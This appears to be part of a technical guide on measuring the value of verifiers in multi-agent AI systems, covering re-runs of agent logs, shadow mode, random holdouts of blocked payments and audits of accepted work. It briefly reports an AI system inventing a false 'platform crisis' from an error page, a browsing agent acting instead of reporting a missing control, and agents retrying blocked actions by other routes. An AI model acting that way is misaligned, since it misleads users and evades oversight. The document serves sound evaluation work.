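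Even a complete text log may not reproduce a run exactly. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that feeding a saved text back into a model can give slightly different results from continuing the original session, although the differences average out to nearly zero.

One check is to re-run a random sample of logged runs with their original verdicts. The re-runs should succeed about as often as the originals. A clear difference means something is missing from the log, though a match does not prove the log is complete.

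### Comparing a message with its alternatives

C3 samples several messages that the same agent could have written at one point, and runs the rest of the system several times after each. With equal numbers of runs,

estimated value of a message = its average result − the average result of the other messages.

Leaving the message out of its own comparison keeps the estimate right on average, as long as the log meets the condition above and the number of runs does not depend on the results.

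Sampling alone may not show what a verifier's objection was worth. If the verifier rejects an answer nine times in ten, four sampled messages will all be rejections about 66% of the time. C3 would then compare four wordings of the same objection. To compare rejecting with accepting, the evaluator has to insert an acceptance, as in the procedure above.

Deleting the message is a poor substitute because it measures the effect of the agent's presence. Chen and colleagues show that deletion shifts the estimated value of every message at that point by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of those messages, but it can change comparisons between agents. Extra runs don't remove the shift.

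Deleting a verifier's verdict is also ambiguous. Some software treats a missing verdict as an acceptance, as Tanveer's did when a limit cut reviews short, while other software might stop or request the verdict again. Replacing the verdict with an explicit "accept" avoids this ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of deleting a message at 150 places in a three-agent workflow. At the 52 places where the later agents' answers depended most on the message and the sampled messages differed in value, deletion changed the success rate by only 2 percentage points on average. This average combines increases and decreases. Ignoring direction, the average change was 20 percentage points. Part of that is chance, because each comparison used few runs, but it shows that deleting a single verdict can have a large effect even when the average effect is small.

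### How many runs one verdict needs

Let *n* be the number of alternatives, *B* the total number of runs divided equally among them, and *σ*² the variance of the result after a given message. Each alternative gets *B*/*n* runs, so its average has a variance of *σ*²*n*/*B*. The average of the other *n* − 1 alternatives has a variance of *σ*²*n*/(*B*(*n* − 1)). Adding the two gives

variance of the estimate = *σ*²*n*² / (*B*(*n* − 1)).

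For a pass-or-fail result, *σ*² is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. With two alternatives and 16 runs, the variance of the estimate is then 0.25 × 4 / 16 = 0.0625, and the standard error is 0.25. So the estimate of 0.5 in the earlier example could come from a rejection worth almost nothing or one worth almost a whole correct answer.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so reaching 0.05 takes 400. If runs succeed 90% of the time after either verdict, the variance is 0.09 and 144 runs are enough. If accepted answers go out unchanged, only the rejection needs re-running, and 100 runs are enough even in the worst case. At $0.20 per revision, estimating the value of one rejection then costs $20, compared with $86 to check all 1,000 tasks and make all 180 revisions.

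Adding alternatives makes each estimate noisier because each alternative gets fewer runs. With 16 runs split among four alternatives, the standard error is 0.29. More alternatives are useful for finding the best message, but two are enough to compare "accept" with "reject".

The formula does not include the number of agents. In six workflows with 2 to 10 messages, Chen and colleagues observed a variance 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted value. The computation needed to re-run a verdict still depends on how much of the workflow comes after it, since everything before it can be reused.

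### How well C3 ranks messages

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on a two-agent chain in which a "Reasoner" plans the solution to a mathematics problem and an "Actor" carries it out. For each of 100 problems, they sampled four plans and ran the Actor four times on each. They compared the resulting ranking with a reference ranking based on 16 new runs per plan.

The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A learned critic, a small model trained to predict a plan's success rate from its text, reached 0.29. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3's score was close to the highest that could be measured against such a reference.

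The critic needed no runs to score a new plan, so it took much less compute to use. It was trained on only 400 problems, but training it on two or four times as many did not close the gap. A larger critic might do better. The main comparison covers only 79 problems, because on the others at least one of the two methods or the reference gave all four plans the same value.

C3 did much worse in some longer workflows. Chen and colleagues split the four runs for each message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The table shows how closely the two halves agreed, along with two standard deviations calculated from the published variances.

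| Workflow | Spread of the messages' true values | Noise in a four-run average | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

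The first agent in the ten-agent chain, the "Reader", restates the problem. Which restatement the later agents receive makes little difference, so there is almost nothing to rank. Re-running a verdict is similarly uninformative when later agents would reach the same answer whatever the verifier decided.

These ranking tests all evaluated the opening agent, not a verifier. The last agent in the three-agent chain is called "Verifier", but it checks the solution and writes the final answer itself, so it does not accept or reject anything. The noise formula should also apply to verdicts, since it assumes only independent runs with similar variance, but these experiments don't measure how much verdicts differ in value.

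### One verdict or many

Re-running each branch once for 200 different rejections also takes 400 runs. It gives the average value of a rejection with a standard error of about 0.05, the same precision as 400 runs on a single rejection. The average is far more useful for deciding whether to keep a verifier or change its prompt.

Estimating the value of each rejection separately from a few runs can be misleading. Suppose that all 180 rejections in the running example are worth the same, with success rates of two-thirds after "reject" and one-third after "accept". If the evaluator runs each branch eight times, about 9 rejections will look harmful, 14 will look worthless, and 11 will appear to be worth at least 0.75. An evaluator who studied the "best" and "worst" rejections would be trying to explain differences produced by chance. Anyone who selects verdicts this way should estimate their values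 again with new runs.

Estimating the value of a single verdict is worthwhile when the decision concerns that case alone, such as an incident that cost a lot of money. It also takes few runs when the effect is large. If all four runs succeed after "reject" and all four fail after "accept", eight runs are enough to show a difference, because a split that extreme would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

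Training needs a value for every message, but the values don't have to be precise because training averages over thousands of problems. Chen and colleagues trained their two-agent chain with only eight runs per problem, four for each of two plans, so the standard error for a plan could be as high as 0.35. The trained system still scored 82.8% on a mathematics benchmark, versus 74.5% for the best alternative training method they tested.

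*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of re-running many objections once each. Its agent solves competitive programming problems and checks its programs against extra tests it generates. These tests are imperfect because the expected outputs come from a majority vote among simple programs that a model also wrote. In a trial on 117 programs that had passed the public tests, the extra tests flagged 40 of the 51 wrong programs and 19 of the 66 correct ones.

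The researchers took the 19 false alarms and ran the agent from the same intermediate state with and without the extra tests.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Succeeded both with and without the extra tests | 14 |
| Failed both with and without them | 5 |
| Succeeded only without them | 0 |

None of the false alarms caused the agent to lose a correct answer, but in the 14 successful cases it took 5.64 more steps on average. On one problem, it responded to a false alarm with several rounds of brute-force checks, found no real counterexample, and submitted its original, correct solution. Counting only damaged answers would miss this extra work.

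With only 19 cases, the 95% interval for the share of false alarms that cause harm extends to about 18%. The result also depends on this agent's ability to test an objection before acting on it. A more compliant agent might have discarded correct programs. To find the average value of an alarm, Wang and colleagues would also have to re-run the 40 justified alarms the same way.

### Editing failed runs

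Re-running can also test an explanation of why a system failed. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to debug Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs other agents, such as one that browses the web. Failed runs often contain several attempts with different plans, so a language model first divides the log into attempts. For each attempt, it names a suspected error and writes a change to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. DoVer then restores the state before the suspected error, applies the change and runs Magentic-One to the end, three times per change.

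Ma and colleagues count the explanation as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but the system made little or no progress. The table leaves out 16 explanations they classed as partly supported.

| Tasks | Failed runs edited | Changes tested | Re-runs that succeeded | Supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
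| AssistantBench | 23 | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 25 | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 25 | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 15 | 18 |

A different multi-agent system, tested on school mathematics problems, succeeded in 49% of re-runs. These figures are shares of re-runs, although the paper sometimes describes them as the share of failures recovered. Failed runs in the table received an average of between 2.5 and 4 changes each, so the share of failed runs with at least one successful repair could be quite different.

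Ma and colleagues also report no re-runs from the same point with the original message left in place. This control is important because they selected runs that had failed, and agents often succeed on a second attempt without any help. If 15% of these unchanged re-runs would have succeeded, a success rate of 18% with the changes would be an improvement of only 3 percentage points. Chance could matter even more in the mathematics experiment, because that system had solved 91% of the problems on its first run.

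They compared their method with two others that criticise the final answer and then try to improve it. Neither repaired any of the 26 failed runs on the mixed GAIA tasks. But both started from the end of the failed run, so the comparison doesn't show how often an unchanged restart from the middle would have succeeded.

### Why a failure can have several culprits

Ma and colleagues report that several different changes could each repair the same failed run, though they don't say how often this happened. This is a problem for any method that tries to name one responsible agent. Suppose a generator makes an error and a verifier accepts it. Re-running the original messages succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 90% after correcting the generator's answer and 80% after changing the verdict to "reject". The two changes increase the success rate by 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 1.5 for a single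 failed task. These gains come from two ways of fixing the same failure, so they can't be used as shares of the blame.

The same applies to crediting a verifier with preventing a failure. When two verifiers catch some of the same errors, the first one's rejection can appear almost worthless in a re-run because the second would have caught the error anyway.

People who read logs also have trouble attributing a failure to a single agent and step. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs in which human annotators had named the agent and step responsible, and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those 14 runs, the system had made several attempts, each with its own possible error. In five, the failure came from how the agents worked together. In one run, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one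 instead of reporting the problem.

A re-run supports a narrower statement, such as "changing this verdict raised the success rate from 10% to 80% in 20 runs of each version". The operator can then choose the repair that is easiest or most likely to help on other tasks, and that repair may not involve any agent's judgement. In one inconclusive case, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files. After that, changes to the orchestrator's messages solved this case and two other inconclusive cases.

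## Estimating the harm prevented when a blocked action has no outcome

When a verifier blocks a payment, a deletion or a software release, nobody learns whether the action would have done harm. Re-running the log cannot show this, because it cannot reproduce the action's effects in the outside world.

Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the running example are payments and the verifier blocks the 180 it rejects. A grader labelled every case, so the earlier tables can divide these 180 into 140 wrong payments and 40 correct ones. The operator of a live system sees only that 180 payments were blocked.

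Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come only from defendants the judge chose to release.

### Why a count of blocks is misleading

A team that reports every block as a prevented error counts the 40 false alarms as successes. It can also raise its figure by blocking more payments. If a stricter verifier blocks 400 payments, of which 150 are wrong, the count rises from 180 to 400, but the verifier prevents only 10 more errors and delays 210 more correct payments. If a prevented error saves $1,000 and a delayed payment costs $100, the change saves $10,000 and costs $21,000.

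Because precision falls when errors are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of blocks even in a good system. *How we built it*, by the online payments company Stripe, says that around 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that Stripe's fraud detector, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, even if Radar blocked every fraudulent payment, only about half of its blocks would be right.

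Missing outcomes can also distort a published error rate. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month test of Daredevil, a tool that asks app users to verify their payment method. Daredevil passed 7,612 suspicious payments and blocked 4,862. Customers later disputed 12 of the passed payments, and the paper gives a false-negative rate of 0.16%. That rate is the share of passed payments that were fraudulent. The share of fraud that Daredevil missed also depends on how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. It missed about 0.25% of the fraud if all 4,862 were, but about 11% if only 100 were.

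*SR-Fraud* (2026) tests an AI fraud-detection agent on 16,140 payments that earlier checks had allowed, 813 of which were fraudulent. The agent's recall is therefore measured only on fraud those checks missed, so it doesn't show whether the agent could replace them.

### Logging verdicts without enforcing them

The most complete remedy is a trial period, often called shadow mode, in which the verifier judges every action but blocks none. In the running example, all 180 flagged payments go out, and the operator learns that 140 were wrong. The 95% interval for precision is 71–83%.

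The trial lets through 140 wrong payments that the verifier could have stopped. If the system had no verifier before, the trial only delays the protection. Switching off a verifier that is already in use is harder to justify, because it allows errors that the system had been stopping.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a trial mode for policies, the rules that control what AI agents may do. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the software checks every request against the policy but only logs the result. It also counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. A count that stays at zero means enforcing the policy would not block current traffic. A high count is harder to interpret because someone still has to find out which of those requests did harm. If two trial policies would each block the same request, the software counts it once for each policy, so adding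 the counts can overstate how many requests the two would block together.

A trial can also produce too few verdicts to judge. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a checker that looks for text in which an AI system has turned an internal error into something plausible but false. In one past example, the system had invented a "platform crisis" from an error page and written an analysis of it. On its first run in trial mode, the checker raised a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed. It raised no more false alarms over the next 26 days. Wu then allowed its verdicts to affect quality scores and alert a person, but the checker issued no verdicts in 12 days. Wu reports its precision as undefined instead of treating the lack of verdicts as a success.

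If the checker flags nothing, there may have been no errors, it may have missed them, or it may not have been working. During development, a fault silently disabled Wu's enforcing mode, and in offline tests the checker caught all six failures of known kinds but none of the four of new kinds. Planting an occasional error during the trial would help tell these explanations apart.

Wu also set the conditions for enforcement before reading the trial data, and defined true and false alarms before enforcement began. These are sensible precautions when the person who built a checker also decides whether it is ready.

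A trial period does not show what an agent would do after a block. The agent might correct the payment, give up, or send the money another way. In the last case, the block would not prevent the harm.

### Releasing a random share of blocked actions

A holdout keeps the verifier in force but lets a small, random share of its rejected actions go ahead. It suits actions that the operator can reverse or afford, such as small payments to regular suppliers. The operator releases 18 of the 180 blocked payments, and 14 prove to be wrong. The estimate for all 180 is

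180 × 14/18 = 140 wrong payments.

The 95% interval for the share of correct blocks is 55–91%, or about 99 to 164 of the 180 blocks. That range is narrow enough to show that most of the blocks were probably right, but too wide to choose between two similar verifiers. Narrowing the margin to about 10 percentage points either way would take around 66 releases, or 660 blocks if one in ten is released.

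The choice must be random, because a person asked to pick 18 payments would probably pick those that looked harmless, and the estimate would be too low. The operator also has to wait for the results, which can take weeks or months for card payments. The usual evidence of card fraud is a chargeback, in which the customer disputes the payment and gets the money back.

If each wrong payment costs $1,000, the 14 in this holdout cost $14,000, a tenth of the $140,000 the verifier would save by blocking all 140. The operator should set a limit on this cost in advance.

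Stripe has used this method to evaluate its fraud detector. Manapat, who worked there, described the use of randomness in live payment screening at a 2015 conference and more fully in a 2018 talk. In the simplest version in the 2018 talk, Stripe blocks payments with a risk score above 50 but releases 5% of them at random. Stripe can also use the released payments to test other thresholds and any number of new models, whereas an ordinary trial compares only the versions that are running.

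Manapat warns in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that payments are not independent, because a fraudster whose card fails may keep trying. If each attempt had a 10% chance of release, at least one of ten attempts would get through 65% of the time. Stripe therefore allows or blocks the whole payment session. An AI agent may also retry a blocked action, so the operator should make one random choice per task and apply it to every attempt.

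### Releasing risky actions less often

Releasing every blocked action at the same rate wastes money on cases where the verifier is almost certainly right. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the outcome is least certain, and very few at the highest scores. The operator can also release fewer of the payments that would lose the most money if releasing them were a mistake.

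The estimate must then allow for the different rates. If an action has a release probability of *q*, each released case stands for 1/*q* blocked ones, so

estimated number of wrong blocks = sum of 1/*q* over the released actions that proved wrong.

This is called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose 150 of the blocked payments are small and 30 are large.

| Blocked payments | Number | Chance of release | Released | Proved wrong | Weight of each | Estimated wrong blocks |
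|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | 1 in 10 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Large | 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The total is again 140, but 30 of that comes from one payment. If that payment had been correct, the estimate would have been 110.

The effect on the estimated money saved is much greater. If a wrong small payment costs $200 and a wrong large one costs $10,000, the estimated saving is $322,000. If the one large payment released had been correct, the estimate would be $22,000. A random draw also has a 36% chance of releasing none of the 30 large payments, and the estimate then leaves them out. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can be far off.

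Stripe ran into this problem when it calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. If it released only 1 in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment had a weight of 10,000, and both estimates moved sharply when one entered or left the window.

A low effective sample size is a useful warning sign. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 16 released payments, it is 180² / 2,400, or 13.5. *RAW* (2026), which measures how users respond when a chatbot refuses a request, treats weighted results as suggestive at best if the effective sample size is below 100.

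Manapat suggests estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the released cases. That works with plenty of data, but resampling a single large payment cannot show how large payments differ from each other. Reporting the two groups separately is clearer because readers can see that the figure for large payments rests on one case. The operator can then collect data for longer or release large payments more often.

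### Estimates that release nothing

Sometimes no one is allowed to release a blocked action to see what would have happened. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, notes that control groups let bad activity into a payment system and that product or regulatory constraints often rule them out. There are still ways to estimate how many blocks were right.

The simplest method uses a false-rejection rate from earlier tests. In the running example, 760 of the allowed payments turn out to be correct. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct payments, those 760 are 95% of 800 correct payments, and the verifier blocked the other 40 or so by mistake. That leaves about 140 correct blocks out of 180. Using the earlier interval for the false-rejection rate, 3.7–6.7%, gives 125 to 151 correct blocks. This range looks more precise than the holdout estimate, but it assumes that the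 verifier behaves in live use as it did in the test. If the true rate were 10%, about 96 of the blocks would be correct.

An operator can also compare two verifiers without releasing anything that either one blocks. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this possible. Suppose the operator randomly assigns 1,000 payments to each verifier. The first blocks 180 payments and lets 60 wrong ones through, while the second blocks 100 and lets 110 wrong ones through. Because the assignment was random, both received about the same number of wrong payments, so the first stopped about 50 more. It blocked 80 more payments in total, so about 30 of the extra blocks were false alarms. Chance could move the figure of 50 by about 24 either way. The comparison does not show how many errors either verifier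 prevented in total.

Old records are enough to test a stricter verifier but not a more lenient one. D'Amour met this problem at a company that was considering AI for decisions on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would refuse, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would approve. For these cases, D'Amour can at best give a range, by assuming first that all the loans would have been repaid and then that all would have defaulted. If a new verifier would allow 30 of the 180 blocked payments, the number of errors it lets through is uncertain by up to 30.

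Tocker tries to narrow this kind of range with a statistical model, trained on allowed payments, whose outcomes are known, that estimates what share of the blocked payments were fraudulent. Tocker tested several versions on a public set of 284,807 card payments, treating 100 of the riskiest as if a simple policy had blocked them. The best version matched each blocked payment with ten allowed ones of similar predicted risk, and its estimates were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

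The uncertainty estimates were less reliable. In simulations where the model had the wrong form, 95% intervals from the four methods that modelled the outcome contained the true value only 72–76% of the time. Inverse-probability weighting did much worse in Tocker's simulations than it should in a holdout, probably because a fixed rule determined what was blocked. Weighting works only if every kind of payment has some chance of being allowed. If a verifier always blocks payments to new foreign accounts, there are no allowed payments of that kind to learn from.

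De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. A modelled estimate is therefore best checked against a small holdout, which can reveal a large error.

### Replaying the action in a sandbox

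A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system in which an action cannot do real damage. To test a blocked deletion, the operator restores a recent backup in the sandbox, carries out the deletion, and runs the next day's jobs to see what fails. For a blocked software release, the operator installs the new version on test servers and sends it copies of real requests.

The result depends on what the simulated copy leaves out. A sandbox can show that a payment would go to an account that does not match the invoice, but not whether the recipient would return the money. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, places replay in a simulated copy before shadow mode and limited live use. In that sequence, simulation finds problems early but does not replace evidence from the real system.

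Even an accurate replay may not show whether an effect was wanted. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that writes tests for risky code changes before they go live. A test raises an alert if it passes on the old code and fails on the new. Over about six weeks, the researchers took 41 alerts to engineers and asked whether the change in behaviour was intended. The engineers immediately confirmed 8 as real bugs (20%, 95% interval 10–34%). An evaluator who counted all 41 alerts as prevented bugs would have reported about five times as many.

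Becker and colleagues then analysed the 8 bugs and judged that 4 would have caused serious failures. This is a good example of looking past the block to what would have happened without it. However, they built the tool themselves, and the paper doesn't estimate how many of the 4 a human reviewer or a later test would have caught anyway.

Operators can check a sandbox by replaying actions that the verifier allowed and comparing the sandbox's results with the real ones. If the sandbox shows no problem with half the payments that later proved wrong, operators can have little confidence in its results for blocked payments.

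### Asking experts what would have happened

When a hospital pharmacist notices a dangerous dose and the doctor changes it, nobody learns whether the original prescription would have harmed the patient, so researchers ask experts to judge how likely the harm was. An action blocked by a verifier also has no outcome to observe.

*Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital* (Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues, 2014) estimates the harm prevented by a year of pharmacist interventions at an Irish hospital. The lead researcher gave each intervention a probability of harm from a fixed scale. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of harmful events.

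| Judged probability of harm | Interventions | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 683 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,514 | 151.4 |
| 0.4 | 1,101 | 440.4 |
| 0.6 | 119 | 71.4 |
| Total | 4,257 | 670.0 |

The hospital recorded 3,417 interventions with some chance of preventing harm, but the expected number of events prevented was 670. At €1,057 per event, that comes to about €708,000, which is 8.64 times the estimated cost of the pharmacists' time.

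The result depends heavily on the scale. About two-thirds of the expected events come from the 0.4 category, so lowering that value to 0.2 would cut the total by a third. The result also depends on whether doctors followed the advice, which the hospital did not record for 69% of the interventions. When Gallagher and colleagues counted only the known acceptances, the ratio fell from 8.64 to 2.59.

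Experts may also disagree about the harm. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when experts agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Study | Who judged what | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of the Effect of a Safe Medication Strategy* | Two study pharmacists, on the severity of medication problems and the value of the advice | 0.904 |
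| *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* | Six reviewers, on whether 50 drug reactions were avoidable | 0.31 |
| *Introducing a pharmacist-led transmural care program to reduce drug-related problems* | A geriatrician and a pharmacist, on the clinical impact of 141 interventions | 0.185 |

In the last of these studies, the geriatrician rated 15 interventions as having a major impact and the pharmacist rated none that highly. An estimate based on major harms prevented would be either 15 or zero, depending on who graded them. The two pharmacists with a kappa of 0.904 worked on the same study and may have shared an understanding of the scale. Close agreement also doesn't prove that the judgements were right.

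*Impact of pharmacist-led microbiology result follow-up post-discharge* reserves the top category of its scale for cases where failure to intervene "may have resulted in significant patient harm", which records that harm was possible but not how likely it was. *The Role of Community Pharmacists* uses a scale from −1, for an intervention that seemed harmful, to 3, for one that averted a potentially fatal accident. A scale for blocked actions also needs a negative value, because blocking an urgent payment, for example, can do harm.

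In the running example, at least two people should grade each blocked payment independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict. Each should estimate the probability of harm and its cost as separate numbers. Mixing in allowed payments with known results would show whether their estimates are too high. If they give 50 such payments an average probability of harm of 0.6 and only 15 did harm, their probabilities for similar blocked payments are probably also about twice what they should be.

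### Actions that nobody should release

Some blocked actions, such as deleting a hospital's patient records, are too dangerous to release even once in 10,000 times to measure a verifier's precision. Less dangerous actions can also harm people who never agreed to the experiment, such as a customer whose money goes to a fraudster. Before starting a holdout, the operator should list the actions to exclude, arrange to compensate anyone harmed, and decide how large a loss would end the holdout early.

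The excluded actions need a separate estimate, because results from safer actions may not apply to them. Simulation and expert judgement can provide one. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a similar approach to predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions leave some patients' potential for recovery unknown. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and expert estimates for the others, and keeps the two groups separate.

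Suppose 20 of the 180 blocked payments would be impossible to recover and are excluded from the holdout. If we estimate from the holdout that 78% of the other 160 were wrong, the verifier stopped about 124 wrong payments among those 160 and between 0 and 20 among the excluded ones. The total is therefore fairly certain, at 124 to 144, but the money saved is much less so. At $1,000 for each recoverable error and $50,000 for each irrecoverable one, the saving is between $124,000 and $1,124,000. If experts put the chance that each of the 20 was wrong at 40–70%, the range narrows to between $524,000 and $824,000, but most of that value depends on their judgement.

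## Estimating the errors that no checker found

A holdout shows how many of the verifier's rejections were right. Recall also depends on how many errors the verifier accepted, which nobody knows in live use. In the running example, an answer key showed that 60 of the 820 accepted answers were wrong. Without the key, the log doesn't show which answers are wrong or how many there are, and an error is noticed only when it causes trouble, which may take months or never happen.

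Counting only the known errors overstates the verifier's recall. If the verifier catches 140 of 200 errors and customers complain about 10 of the 60 it misses, recall appears to be 140 of 150, or 93%, when it is really 70%. Complaints also over-represent errors that customers notice and dislike, so an operator will hear about overcharges sooner than undercharges.

The operator can estimate the errors that no checker found by auditing a random sample of accepted work, comparing what two verifiers found, or planting errors and counting how many the verifier misses.

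### Auditing a sample of accepted work

Suppose the operator draws 82 of the 820 accepted answers at random, has a person check them, and finds 6 wrong. Each audited answer stands for ten, so the estimate is

820 × 6/82 = 60 missed errors,

and recall is 140 / (140 + 60), or 70%. The 95% interval for the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 3.4–15%, which puts recall between roughly 53% and 83%.

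Pooling all the cases with known labels without weighting them gives 140 errors that the verifier rejected and 6 that it accepted, for a recall of 96%. This figure is much too high because the operator checked every rejection but only a tenth of the acceptances. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and the usual correction goes back to Begg and Greenes (1983).

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients screened for cancer by imaging. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Imaging detects 50 of the 55 cancers confirmed by biopsy, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the corrected detection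 rate is 57%.

This correction assumes that only the verdict affects which cases get checked. If auditors choose accepted answers that look suspicious, they will probably find more errors than they would in a random sample, and the estimate of missed errors will be too high. The operator can still audit risky work more often by choosing cases at random within each group and giving each group its own weight, as in the holdout for large and small payments. The same approach works when several verifiers judge the same work. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies it to three screening tests, using the patients whose condition doctors had verified to estimate how many of the others had it.

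Auditors make mistakes too. If the human auditor recognises only 80% of wrong answers, the 6 found in the sample represent about 75 missed errors instead of 60, and estimated recall falls to 65%. An auditing model that resembles the verifier could miss the same errors the verifier missed, which are the ones the audit is meant to find.

Checking more accepted answers usually improves the estimate more than checking more rejections. Even if the operator estimates the figure of 140 only from a holdout of 18 released rejections, the interval for recall widens only slightly, to about 51–84%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the audit, which found only 6 errors.

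### When the audit finds one error or none

Audits are much less informative when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, the verifier in the running example accepts 937 of every 1,000 answers, and 6 of those are wrong. An audit of 82 accepted answers has a 58% chance of finding none of the 6, which would put estimated recall at 100%. If the audit finds one, the estimates are about 11 missed errors and 55% recall.

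Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in the cancer example. The table keeps the number of biopsies fixed and varies only how many of the 40 patients with normal images have cancer.

| Cancers found among 40 normal images | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. Finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

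If an audit finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen accepted answers, the true error rate among accepted answers is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 82 checks the limit is 3.7%, or about 34 missed errors among the 937 accepted answers. Recall could therefore be as low as 29%, and reporting that lower limit is more honest than reporting 100%. Pooling audits over several months narrows the range, as long as the generator and verifier have not changed.

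False alarms by the auditor also matter more when errors are rare. If the auditor marks 1% of correct answers as wrong, a check of all 937 answers would produce about 9 false alarms and find at most 6 real errors. A second person should therefore examine each error the audit reports. There will be few of them, so this takes little work.

### From recall to the error rate of released work

Users of the system notice how much of the work they receive is wrong, not the verifier's recall. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula that connects the two. Let *p* be the base error rate, *r* the recall and *x* the share of all work that the verifier rejects. Then

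error rate of accepted work = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *x*).

The numerator is the share of all work that is wrong and accepted, and the denominator is the share of all work that is accepted. In the running example, the fraction is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.82 = 7.3%, or 60 of 820, which is the rate the audit estimated.

A low error rate in accepted work is therefore weak evidence of a good verifier. With the same recall and a base error rate of 2%, only 0.64% of accepted answers are wrong, because the generator makes fewer mistakes. A verifier that rejected work at random would have a recall equal to *x*, and the formula would give *p*, the error rate with no verifier. So the useful comparison is between the error rate of accepted work and the base error rate.

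The formula also shows that better recall prevents more errors when errors are common. Gulati and Wunder had three small open models solve mathematics problems and judge their own answers. They sent the 5% of answers that looked most doubtful for review, and compared the model's own verdict with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity. On school mathematics, the probe raised recall by 22.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 10.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But the error rate of the unreviewed answers fell more for Llama (2.0 points) than for Gemma (1.4 points), because Llama made about three times as many errors.

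Recall is also limited when the operator can review only a fixed share of the work. Llama got 49.4% of the harder problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could find at most about 10.1% of the errors. The probe's recall was 10.1%, so almost every answer it selected for review was wrong. A reader who saw only the recall figure would think the probe had failed.

The formula covers only the work that the verifier accepts. In the running example, the system also delivers 180 revised answers. The generator failed to repair 70 of these and damaged 10 that had been correct, so 80 are wrong. This error rate of 44% is six times the rate for accepted answers. An audit should sample revised work separately, because it is easy to assume that a revision fixed the problem.

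### Comparing what two verifiers found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. Software engineers have used this capture-recapture method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

Suppose one verifier finds 40 real errors in a set of documents and another finds 30, with 20 errors common to both. The second verifier found half of the first one's errors. If it also found half of all the errors, its 30 are half of the total:

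estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the verifiers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain undetected. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimated total could be off by about 10 in either direction by chance.

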